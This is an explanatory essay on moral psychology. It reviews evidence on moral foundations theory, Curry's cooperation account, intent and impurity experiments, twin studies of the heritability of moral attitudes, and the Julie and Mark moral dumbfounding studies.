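Most research on the theory uses a questionnaire of 30 scored questions, which Graham, Haidt and others published in 2011. In one half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether someone was cruel (care) or whether some people were treated differently from others (fairness). In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history" (loyalty) or that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed (purity). American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Graham and colleagues found the same political pattern in all 12 world regions they examined, and only small differences between East and West. But everyone answered in English on an American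 website, so the Asian participants were probably unusually Westernised.

If there are five foundations, people's answers to the six purity questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers about loyalty. Researchers test this with a statistical model that sorts the questions into five groups. A common measure of the model's fit, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect fit, and by convention a good model scores at least 0.95. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) collected the scores from earlier studies. The five-group model scored 0.82 among 26,014 Americans, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.75 in Finland and 0.68 among students in each of South Korea, Hungary and Sweden. These scores fall well short of 0.95, though the model usually fitted better than models with fewer groups. When researchers used only the half of the questionnaire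 about relevance, the score rose to 0.94, with similar improvement in Western and non-Western countries. Some of the poor fit may therefore come from mixing two kinds of question.

Even if the theory's model fits the data well in each country, scores can be compared between countries only if the same score means the same thing in each. Suppose Iranians and Americans value loyalty equally, but Iranians interpret a question about their country's history as a question about its government. Their average scores would differ even though their loyalty didn't. When Iurino and Saucier gave a 20-question version of the questionnaire to 8,055 people in 27 countries, they found little support for the five groups and concluded that the scores were not comparable. Outside the West, the care questions were especially weakly related to one another, as were the fairness questions. This is a problem for the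 theory because even many of its critics accept that care and fairness are moral concerns everywhere.

Zakharin and Bates regrouped the existing questions. In data from 11,496 participants, including samples from the United States, Australia and China, a model with seven groups fit well. It separates purity from sanctity, and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country.

### Equality and proportionality

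In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced a replacement for the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most people who take part in psychology experiments.) Their main change was to split fairness into equality and proportionality. If two painters earn £300 for a job and one did twice as much work as the other, equality gives each of them £150, while proportionality gives £200 to the one who did more and £100 to the other. People defend both divisions as fair. The old fairness questions were mostly about equality, so someone who cared a great deal about people getting what they had earned could score low on fairness.

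Ten years earlier, Graham and colleagues had argued that equality didn't need its own foundation. They reasoned that fairness means reward in proportion to contribution, so equal shares are fair when everybody has contributed equally. But Meindl and colleagues found in 2019 that beliefs about equality and proportionality were separable. The two beliefs aren't opposites either, because a person can think that pay should follow merit and also want a more equal society.

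Atari and colleagues developed the new questions in three studies covering 25 populations, each answering in its own language. The largest study had 3,902 participants in 19 populations, about 205 in each. They report that the six groups of questions worked well across these cultures and predicted other attitudes better than the old questions. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that women put more weight than men on equality and purity, and that religious people scored higher on these two and on loyalty and authority. Conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and liberals on care and equality. However, proportionality also appeals to people on the left, according to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. Cultures differed in how the foundations related to one another and in which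 were most influential.

The new questionnaire is clearly better, but its respondents were educated enough to fill in a survey online. Graham and colleagues themselves think that evidence from hunter-gatherers and small farming or herding societies should count for more than evidence from modern Western ones, because their lives are closer to the conditions in which the foundations presumably evolved.

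Even a perfect questionnaire could not show much about whether moral foundations are inborn. Answers can go together because one inborn sensitivity produces them all, or because the same people taught them all. A child whose church preaches chastity, clean living and reverence will probably endorse all three as an adult. The number of foundations has also changed with the choice of questions, which is normal for a theory under development but makes it hard to treat any particular list as a list of inborn parts. At least one study found no sign that foundation scores are heritable, but this does not rule out inborn foundations. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so it can be low even for a trait nearly everyone is born with, such as having two legs.

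### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry derives a different list from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others do. He thinks morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, give his seven kinds:

- helping family
- loyalty to one's group
- returning favours
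- bravery
- deference to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting property

Hamilton's rule explains helping family, and Trivers's work explains returning favours. Respect for property solves a different problem. If two people fight over a mango, both may get hurt, and the winner may lose more in the fight than the mango is worth. They avoid the fight if both follow the rule that whoever had it first keeps it.

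Fu and Rizoiu regard Haidt's and Curry's theories as largely complementary, since Curry's group loyalty and deference correspond to Haidt's loyalty and authority. But Curry also has separate domains for family, bravery and property, which Haidt's list lacks, and he doesn't count purity or care as separate moral domains.

In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for the seven kinds of behaviour in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 passages in which people judged one of them, and the judgement was favourable in all but one. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Curry, Mark Alfano and Marc Cheong later used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven in accounts of another 196 societies, bringing the total to 256. Most of the seven appeared in most societies in every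 region of the world.

This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of cooperation, and it covers small societies that online surveys miss. It is weaker evidence that morality *consists* of cooperation, because the researchers searched for seven kinds of cooperation and would not have noticed a moral rule about something else. Counting words is also a crude way to detect approval. Curry describes the seven kinds as both biological and cultural solutions, so his theory can be right whether people inherit the rules or work them out.

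### Whether every wrong is a harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks one foundation is enough. In his theory, people judge an act wrong when they perceive someone intentionally making someone else suffer, even if the victim isn't real. Sam Harris, who holds a similar view, gives the example of a believer who condemns the desecration of a Qur'an. The believer almost surely thinks that some harm will come to the believer's people, in this life or the next.

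Graham and colleagues object that Gray has to stretch "harm" until it covers anything people think is bad. This is a real danger, since a theory that counts every condemned act as harmful could never be shown to be wrong. They also argue that people judge more harshly when they feel disgust unrelated to the act being judged, such as from a bad smell in the room. Landy and Goodwin weakened this argument in 2015 when they pooled the experiments and found an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is tiny.

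Judgments of accidents provide a better argument that people don't judge impurity simply as a kind of harm. In 2011 Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported four experiments in which people judged harmful or impure acts done deliberately or by mistake. People thought putting poison in a colleague's coffee was much less wrong if it was an accident, but washing one's mouth out with urine was only slightly less wrong if it was an accident. This difference would be odd if people judged both acts by whether anyone meant to cause suffering. Young and Saxe tentatively suggested that judging intentions helps people find good partners, while purity rules mark who belongs to the group, which depends more on what people do than on why they do it.

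Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated one of Young and Saxe's experiments with five times as many people. Each participant read one story in which a man either poisoned a cousin or had sex with a long-lost sibling, knowingly or unknowingly. They found the same difference as Young and Saxe, and it was slightly larger. But they tested only one pair of acts, so the result could be due to something peculiar to those acts.

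Poison and urine differ in more than harm and purity. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney showed in 2015 that the impure acts in such experiments tend to be weirder and less serious than the harmful ones. People also tend to do the impure acts to themselves. Kupfer and colleagues therefore wrote 14 pairs of ordinary nuisances that affected other people. In one pair, somebody leaving a lift either pressed the buttons for every floor or farted. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of act in how much intention mattered.

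Sweetman and Ryan McManus returned to the question in 2026 in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*. They extended the 14 pairs to 70 and tested them on 226 people. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated harmful acts about 2.4 points more wrong when done on purpose rather than by accident. For impure acts, the difference was about 1.9 points. The half-point gap between the two was statistically significant, and it was still about 0.4 after Sweetman and McManus allowed for how weird the acts seemed. Kupfer and colleagues had found a gap of the same size, but their 14 pairs were too few. Even with unlimited participants, they would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a small effect.

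The difference is therefore real, but it is much smaller than the first experiments suggested, and intention matters a great deal for both kinds of act. In this experiment people also rated the impure acts as no less harmful than the others. Gray could take this as a sign that people see harm in impurity, but it also makes the half-point gap harder for him to explain, because perceived harm was about equal and weirdness didn't account for the rest. Sweetman and McManus think their results could come from several moral systems or from one system that works a little differently for different acts. Sweetman and Newman had already noted that separate systems would not have to be inborn, since people could learn them.

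### The dispute over innateness

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that the theory's claim of innateness had little support. They considered such a claim "hand waving" unless it was supported by genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or at least consistent with their findings. They thought the foundations fitted badly with what neuroscientists knew about how the brain is organised and develops. The list of foundations also seemed arbitrary to them, and they suggested that industry and modesty could be included with as much justification.

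Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a fuller account of the mental mechanisms they proposed. Two years later, Graham and colleagues accepted that infants were a crucial test but refused to look for genes. They argued that geneticists could not yet find genes that explained even 5 per cent of the differences in people's height, so nobody could expect to find the genes for loyalty. Geneticists have since explained far more of the variation in height, but the argument is still sound in that a trait can be inborn even if nobody has found the genes involved.

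The other half of Graham and colleagues' defence is weaker. They cite the finding that nearly all personality traits are heritable as support for the view that much of the mind is innate. Heritability can't show, however, that people share an inborn first draft. They also cite a 2007 study in which infants preferred a helpful puppet, but the 37 laboratories that tried to repeat the result in 2025 found no such preference. Suhler and Churchland may have asked for too much, but the evidence Graham and colleagues offered instead has weakened since 2013.

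### What universality can prove

Even if every society valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, those values could be shared solutions to shared problems, as Prinz argues of fire and clothing. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that every society has found ways to carry water and that no instinct is needed to explain it. A food taboo might likewise be a sensible response to food that made people ill.

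They therefore look for signs of a foundation in other primates, or in children too young to have learned it. By their own account, the evidence was uneven. They found none for sanctity in primates or infants, and none for authority in infants, though many primates have hierarchies. Their evidence for fairness came partly from the capuchins that refused cucumber, a result they already described as disputed. Their evidence for sanctity includes "cooties", a children's game about imaginary contagion that appears at seven or eight without adult encouragement. By that age, though, most children who play it have heard a good deal about germs and washing their hands.

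The reverse argument, that variation across cultures shows morality is learned, is no stronger. The theory allows a culture to suppress a foundation, as Nazi Germany did when it treated compassion as softness. Hunter-gatherers are generally egalitarian, which seems to count against an authority foundation, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that they must restrain men who try to dominate the rest to stay that way. Boehm may well be right, but if a foundation can be inborn and still missing from a whole society's morality, surveys of adult values will rarely be evidence against it.

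Some patterns of variation fit both explanations. People in countries with a history of more infectious disease score higher on purity, loyalty and authority, even after controlling for national income. An evolved defence against infection could produce this, and so could many generations of parents teaching caution in places where infections often killed people.

An inborn response should sometimes misfire in ways that a learned solution would not. Sexual aversion between siblings, for example, also seems to develop between unrelated children who grow up together. Care seems to misfire in a similar way when people feel protective towards baby seals and cartoon characters with a baby's proportions, although no society needs them to. This suggests an inborn response of tenderness to infant features, but people still have to get from tenderness to the judgement that hurting a child is wrong.

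People may need to inherit much less than five foundations. In *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, Kelly and Stich describe a proposal by Chandra Sripada and Stich that people have innate mechanisms for learning the norms of their community. Combined with the problems that societies share and the ordinary emotions that Prinz thinks are enough to build morality, these mechanisms could explain why all societies have norms and why those norms are so often similar. Moral foundations theory also predicts that children will learn some norms much more easily than others. Researchers could test this with a moral version of the monkey experiment. They would teach children invented rules, some about sharing or respect and some about nothing in particular, with the same amount of practice and approval for each, and see which ones the children began to enforce on others.

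## Twin studies: whether moral differences are inherited

If one cheated ticket buyer stays angry for a month and another shrugs, the cause might be their genes, their upbringing or their individual experiences. Moral reactions seem to run in families from an early age. In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019) presented 56 German children aged three to six with five dilemmas about a rolling ball. In one, somebody could divert the ball from five children so that it hit one child instead. In another, the only way to stop it was to push a child with a big backpack off a bridge and into its path. Several months later, the mothers answered the same dilemmas on paper. Mother and child agreed 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 57.5 per cent when the researchers matched children with mothers at random a thousand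 times.

A boy who agrees with his mother that nobody should shove the child may have learned this from the way she talks about hurting people, or he may have inherited her squeamishness. Dworazik and colleagues accept that it could be either or both. Their study can't separate the two, because the mothers gave the children half their genes and also did much of the upbringing. If agreement came from teaching, one might expect it to rise with the children's age. It did not, but the children were all within about three years of each other. Twin studies are better at separating inheritance from upbringing.

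### The twin design

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in the same home. If genes as well as the home affect how much people mind injustice, identical twins should be more alike in this than fraternal twins.

The usual method divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. The genetic share is *a*. The share *c* covers the shared environment, meaning whatever apart from genes makes twins alike, such as their parents' income or what they heard in church. The rest, *e*, covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors in measurement. The correlation between twins should then be:

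*r*(identical) = *a* + *c*

*r*(fraternal) = ½*a* + *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*a*, so doubling the gap gives the genetic share. This is Falconer's estimate of heritability, after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

*h*² = 2 × (*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal))

In *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* (2022), Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues asked 610 pairs of Norwegian twins, with an average age of 65, how strongly they react to injustice. On questions about the guilt people feel after treating others unjustly, the correlation was 0.26 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins, so heritability is 2 × (0.26 − 0.16) = 0.20. The shared environment accounts for 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, and the remaining 0.74 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ. About a fifth of the variation in guilt is therefore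 associated with genetic differences. The margin of error is at least 20 percentage points either way, because the formula doubles any error in the gap between the two correlations. Researchers now mostly fit statistical models instead of using the formula, but the models rely on the same comparison between identical and fraternal twins.

The formula assumes that *c* is the same for both kinds of twin. This equal-environments assumption could easily be wrong for moral attitudes, because identical twins often spend more time together and have more friends in common. If genes had no effect on guilt, but this extra closeness raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.16 to 0.26, the formula would still give a heritability of 20 per cent. Studies of mental illness have generally found little bias of this kind, but people influence each other's moral opinions more readily than each other's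 risk of schizophrenia.

Other errors lower the estimate. People tend to marry those who share their views, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes, which narrows the gap between the two correlations. Eftedal and colleagues note that twin studies also count as genetic some effects that work through experience. For example, a man with an inherited short temper may get into more quarrels, suffer more insults and become quicker to see injustice.

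### The dispute over moral foundations

Haidt expects the strength of people's moral foundations to differ partly for genetic reasons. Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and others tested this on Australian twins in a 2017 paper. They found little evidence that scores on the foundations were heritable. The scores also changed a good deal over two years, and these shifts did little to explain changes in political attitudes.

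The twins belonged to a panel that Hatemi, Smith and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Genetic and Environmental Foundations of Political, Psychological, Social, and Economic Behaviors*. In the first wave they answered ten questions about the moral foundations, two for each. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt published his journal review of an earlier version of the paper. He argued that two questions per foundation were far too few, and that three of the ten were so poor that his own team had dropped them from the standard questionnaire. He then checked the ten questions on 28,596 people who had answered the full set. The average reliability, or how consistently the questions in a group measure the same thing, was 0.53 for the two-question scores and 0.74 for the standard ones.

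Smith's team had defended the short scores by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with longer, four-question scores. But the longer scores included the same two questions as the short ones. Haidt generated four columns of random numbers and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. He compared the study to asking his eight-year-old son to draw a mountain, asking again two years later, and concluding from the drawings that the mountain had changed.

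Haidt is right that the short scores were unreliable, and the sample was also small, with 97 identical and 154 fraternal pairs in the first wave. If half of the true differences in a foundation were genetic, a measure with a reliability of 0.53 would be expected to show a heritability of only about 0.27. With so few pairs, the margin of error on Falconer's estimate would be nearly 0.50 either way, so a study like this could easily miss a moderate genetic influence.

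However, the second wave used 20 questions, the shortest version Haidt's team endorses. Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed both sets of scores in ways meant to make them look as heritable as possible, for instance by dropping any question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical ones. Their heritability estimates still reached at most 12 to 14 per cent for the ten questions and 23 to 24 per cent for the 20, and models without any genetic influence fitted equally well. The higher estimates from the longer questionnaire are consistent with noise having hidden some of the heritability, but noise alone does not easily explain figures this low.

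That paper's main finding was that moral dilemmas gave better evidence of heritability than the foundations questionnaire. Smith and Hatemi found "consistent and significant evidence of heritability" when twins judged cases like those in research on trolley problems. The panel's political ideology was also strongly heritable, with correlations of 0.67 for identical and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The method could therefore detect genetic influence in this panel, so the problem lies with either the foundations questionnaire or the foundations themselves. In 2019 Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith argued that people's politics predict their foundation scores, which would mean that some people report whatever moral concerns suit the side they are already on. That would be a kind of rationalisation, and it would make the scores a poor guide to inborn sensitivities.

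Zakharin and Bates (2022) obtained much higher figures from two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They estimated heritability at 49 per cent for what the care and fairness answers had in common, and at 66 per cent for what the loyalty, authority and purity answers had in common. Evidence for separate genetic influences on each of the five foundations was less consistent. They thought distinctions such as that between loyalty and authority might be purely learned, but found it equally plausible that their short questionnaires had missed the genetic part. The results therefore support genetic influence on broad moral outlook much better than they support five inherited foundations.

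### Utilitarian attitudes, justice and trust

Other researchers have not used the foundations. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure how far ordinary people's moral attitudes resemble utilitarianism. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People with psychopathic traits tend to approve of the sacrifice, so the dilemmas evidently failed to measure concern for the general good.

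The scale has two parts. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everybody's well-being, however distant they are. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt innocent people for a better overall result. Quillette's *Utilitarianism's Missing Dimensions* (2018) gives an example statement for each. The first is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody else's life in an emergency, and the second is that harming an innocent person is right if it is a necessary means of helping several others. In the general public, the two attitudes were independent, and people with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely correlated.

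Timothy Bates gave the scale to Australian twins and estimated heritability at 58 per cent for impartial beneficence, 42 per cent for instrumental harm and 52 per cent for the whole scale (Kara-Yakoubian 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*). The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, and growing up in the same household made little difference.

This result makes it harder to see utilitarianism as one inborn temperament written up as a theory, because the theory combines two attitudes that seem to have different origins. Philosophers who hold one may come to accept the other through argument. Or the few people who happen to have both may be the ones who become utilitarian philosophers. Bates's title contrasts utilitarian with Kantian moral philosophy, which goes further than the scale allows, because somebody who would neither give up a leg nor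 harm an innocent person might follow Kant or might just be selfish.

In their Norwegian study of justice, Eftedal and colleagues also inferred two separate dispositions. The principled one makes people more sensitive to all injustice, while the opportunistic one makes them quick to feel like victims and slow to see themselves as culprits. The researchers estimated the heritability of the principled disposition at 45 per cent and of the opportunistic one at 69 per cent, and found no sign that the twins' shared upbringing mattered. More opportunistic people were also more in favour of some groups dominating others, and reported less trust and fewer acts of altruism. Surprisingly, principled people were no more altruistic or trusting than anyone else.

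Trust was an exception in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014), a study of Dutch twins and their siblings, parents, spouses and children. Trust is not a moral judgement, but whom one trusts matters a good deal in Trivers's account of reciprocity. Van Lange and colleagues estimated heritability at 5 per cent for trust in other people and 13 per cent for the belief that others trust them, and neither figure was statistically significant. They suggest that trust depends unusually heavily on how other people have behaved. For trust in others, a model of cultural transmission from parents fitted slightly better than one of genetic transmission, though the data ruled out neither. Eftedal and colleagues cite another twin study that did find trust heritable.

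### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it measured | Participants | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Hatemi, reanalysis | Foundations, 10 questions | 97 identical, 154 fraternal pairs | 12–14% at most |
| Smith and Hatemi, reanalysis | Foundations, 20 questions | 542 twins in the wave | 23–24% at most |
| Zakharin and Bates | Two broad groups of foundations | 2,020 people | 49% and 66% |
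| Bates, reported by Kara-Yakoubian | Impartial beneficence; instrumental harm | 439 identical, 627 fraternal twins | 58%; 42% |
| Eftedal and colleagues | Principled; opportunistic sensitivity to justice | 312 identical, 298 fraternal pairs | 45%; 69% |
| Van Lange and colleagues | Trust in others; belief that others trust oneself | 1,012 twins and relatives | 5%; 13% |

Much of the disagreement could come from measurement error. If somebody ticks a box carelessly, their twin is unlikely to make the same slip, so errors make both kinds of twin look less alike. The method counts these errors in *e*, along with real differences in experience. Hatemi and colleagues report that the Australian twins divided ten dollars with a stranger for real money, and about two years later some of them did it again hypothetically. Identical twins are unlikely to match each other more closely than one person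 matches their own earlier answer, and the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.33, compared with 0.75 for political ideology.

The high figures mostly come from studies that remove this noise. Zakharin and Bates, and also Eftedal's team, estimated a factor, meaning whatever lies behind the answers to several related questions. Careless slips on different questions are unrelated, so they mostly drop out of the factor, which makes it look more heritable than any single answer. This is a reasonable way to study a disposition, but the resulting percentage describes variation in the factor, not in the answers. In the Norwegian study, the factors explained on average only 40 per cent of the variation in the answers to each question. Falconer's formula applied to the twins' raw scores for sensitivity to being a victim gives 36 per cent, about half the 69 per cent for the opportunistic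 disposition behind them. The 69 per cent is therefore not the genetic share of the differences in how angry people get when somebody cheats them.

Measurement noise can't fully explain why the heritability estimate for trust in others was only 5 per cent. The measure was fairly stable over two months, with a correlation of 0.76, so a true heritability of one half should have produced an estimate of nearly 40 per cent. However, the number of twins was small, and Van Lange and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

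The choice of questions also affects the results. Zakharin and Bates had found earlier that the standard questionnaire doesn't sort neatly into five foundations, and a score that averages answers with different causes will obscure any genetic influence on each of them. Some people also give high ratings to nearly everything. In the 2022 study, a general factor behind all the foundations was 40 per cent heritable, which may partly reflect a heritable concern with morality and partly a heritable habit of giving high ratings. Hardly any of these studies observed what people did when something was at stake.

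The results are also less independent than they may seem. Smith, Hatemi and Bates all drew on a long-running study of twins in Brisbane, so their work gives little evidence about whether the estimates would be the same elsewhere.

The resemblance between the German mothers and their children is consistent with the finding that the shared home matters little if that resemblance is mostly genetic. A mother's influence may also be strong when her child is five and gone by 65, the average age in the Norwegian study. The twin method can detect a family's influence when there is one. Hatemi and colleagues note that many religious values, and people's attachment to their own ethnic group, seem to depend largely on the social environment.

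### Looking for the genes

A heritability estimate doesn't identify the genes involved. For a time, researchers hoped to find them by choosing a likely gene and comparing people with different versions of it. Marsh, Crowe and colleagues (2011), in *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, chose a gene that affects how the brain recycles serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The gene has a short and a long version, and earlier work had linked the short one to stronger emotional reactions.

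Sixty-five volunteers rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to save five people in a way that would kill one. When the death was a foreseen side effect, the average rating was 4.98 among people with two long copies of the gene, 4.65 among those with one long and one short, and 4.29 among those with two short. When the death was the means of saving the five, the groups did not differ. The result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the group with two short copies had only 13 people. A similar study, described in NEJM Journal Watch, looked at 100 markers in two other genes among 228 students, who each made 36 moral judgements. With that many comparisons, several would look significant by chance unless the researchers corrected for it.

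The 2011 result is probably a false positive. Most findings of this type have not held up. The serotonin gene was the most famous candidate for depression, and in 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested it and 17 others in samples of up to 443,000 people. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than randomly chosen genes. That study did not look at moral judgement, but the same weakness applies, since single common variants usually have tiny effects on behaviour. A study would need about 8,000 people to have a four in five chance of detecting a variant that explained a thousandth of the differences in moral judgement.

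Geneticists now scan the whole genome instead. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues did this for Swedish twins' economic and political preferences, including fairness and trust. They concluded that many genes, each with a small effect, influenced these traits, and that most published single-gene findings about them were probably false. Common genetic variants could account for about half of the heritability that twin and family studies had estimated. The rest may come from rarer variants that the scan didn't cover, or the twin estimates may have been too high, as they would be if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. Either way, the share explained by common variants is decent evidence that the heritability isn't just a product of the twin method.

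### Differences and human nature

The evidence makes it likely that genes account for a moderate part of the differences in moral attitudes among people in a few rich countries. This is to be expected, since genes also account for a moderate part of most differences in personality.

Twin correlations have almost no bearing on whether humans share an inborn moral nature. They compare how far each twin is from the average, so they don't depend on the average itself. If a new gene or a school campaign had made every Norwegian exactly one point angrier about injustice, the correlations would not have changed.

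Heritable differences are just as compatible with learned moral content. Eftedal's team found that the genes behind opportunism about justice overlap with those behind a taste for dominance and a lack of altruism. Such genes may influence a general temperament, such as how much people care about doing better than others, while the rules that people bend in their own favour come from their society. Heritable differences among Australians also do not explain why the Machiguenga made lower offers in the ultimatum game than students in Los Angeles.

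High heritability can count slightly against the claim that natural selection favoured a particular moral disposition, because selection tends to reduce the genetic variation it acts on. If people with a strong sense of justice had left more descendants, the genes for a weak one should have become rare. Eftedal and colleagues suggest that selection may have kept both sorts of people in the population, because cheats do well among cooperators until the cooperators get better at spotting them. That could be right, but the differences would also persist if they had never had much effect on how many children people raised, and we can't tell from twin correlations which explanation is correct.

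## The Julie and Mark story: judgement without reasons

Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France during a college vacation. Alone one night in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be fun to have sex. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, but they agree not to do it again and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people who hear this story say at once that the two did wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, though the siblings used two forms of contraception, or emotional damage, though neither of them was harmed. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) writes that many people finally say they can't explain it and just know it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly holding on to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, without reasons to support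 it.

### Thirty students and a devil's advocate

The story became famous through a very small study, with a final sample of 30 according to McHugh (2018), *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described the study in *Moral dumbfounding*, a report from Lund University's psychology department that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Most writers cite a manuscript from the University of Virginia, whose students took part.

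Besides Julie and Mark, the students considered Heinz, a man who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg had used this dilemma to study moral reasoning, and the team expected people to reason about it. Another story was about a vegetarian laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a human body that the lab is about to cremate. Two other tasks had no moral content. The students were asked to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sell their souls for two dollars by signing a paper that said it wasn't binding.

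The interviewer played devil's advocate. When a student condemned Julie and Mark, his main replies were that nobody had been harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. At first 20 per cent of the students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did, a shift of about four people. The students also admitted they had no reasons, or resorted to calling the act "just wrong", more often for the incest and cannibalism stories than for Heinz.

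The remaining 68 per cent kept their verdict, but they were not necessarily all dumbfounded, since some may still have had a reason. McHugh points out that the report gives neither a count of the dumbfounded nor a test for identifying them. The comparison with Heinz is also flawed because students generally approved of his theft but condemned the acts in the other cases, and condemnation may be harder to defend.

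### Haidt's six links

Haidt used the story to introduce the social intuitionist model, a theory of how intuition, reasoning and other people combine through six links to produce moral judgements. Suppose Ruth hears about Julie and Mark over dinner with friends. She feels a flash of revulsion and at once judges that they did wrong, without being aware of having reasoned about it (the intuitive judgement link). When a friend asks why, she looks for arguments to support her verdict, as a lawyer would for a client (the post-hoc reasoning link).

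She then puts those arguments to her friends (the reasoned persuasion link). Haidt thinks successful arguments work by getting the listener to see the case differently, and so feel differently about it, and that logic contributes little. He cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which changed minds about segregation mostly through metaphors and images. Ruth's friends may also come to agree with her without hearing any argument, simply because they like her and she has made up her mind (the social persuasion link).

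The other two links allow for private reasoning, which Haidt thinks rarely changes a verdict. In the reasoned judgement link, Ruth might argue herself out of her first reaction by logic alone, although the old feeling would probably persist. Haidt concedes that this happens, particularly among philosophers, one of the few groups that research had found to reason well. In the private reflection link, she might imagine being Julie and have a new intuition that conflicts with the old one. She would then follow the stronger intuition or apply a principle to choose between them.

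So reasons still matter in the model, but it implies that people mostly change their minds because of *other people's* reasons. Haidt also says the model only describes how people judge, and accepts that following intuitions often leads to bad public policy.

Some of Haidt's best evidence that people invent reasons comes from outside morality. In a 1966 experiment, people took electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill they had been told would cause palpitations and a fluttering stomach. They put up with four times as much shock as people without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said afterwards that they had thought about the pill. One suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. The experiment shows that people can be badly wrong about why they did something, but they might know more about what causes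 their moral judgements than about what causes their tolerance for electric shocks. Haidt offered his model as a plausible alternative, not as an established fact.

### Whether anyone believed the story

The story is a fair test only if listeners accept that the siblings came to no harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

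An interviewer might argue these doubts away, so Royzman and colleagues repeated the interviews with 28 students, who could pick reasons from a printed list and add their own. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none changed their mind. After the interviewer told them to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of listed reasons they cited fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

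This looks like a textbook case of dumbfounding, but all 21 also said they could not believe the night would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to the 17 students whose answers clashed, all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Some could not explain why they had, but most said they had felt pressure to, or had assumed they must answer as if harm were impossible.

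Participants dropped some reasons that the interviewer had not answered. The risk of hurting the siblings is still an objection even if neither was hurt, just as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. The interviewer in the original study also ruled out disgust as a reason, although Haidt's moral foundations questionnaire later asked people whether disgusting acts are wrong even when nobody is harmed. Participants who said "incest is just wrong" may have been stating a rule rather than failing to find a reason. In a third study, with 53 students, those who gave such answers were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself.

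In that study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason to object. They found 14 who believed that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Only four of them had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only meant to report what most people think. That left one, and the team put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

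One in 53 is too low an estimate of how many students were dumbfounded, because 39 of them could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said. Of the other 14, four condemned the siblings before the follow-up interviews, which put pressure on them to be consistent. The remaining ten seem more interesting to me. Most of the students who thought that nobody was hurt, and who objected only to harm, found nothing wrong, as one would expect if reasons make a difference.

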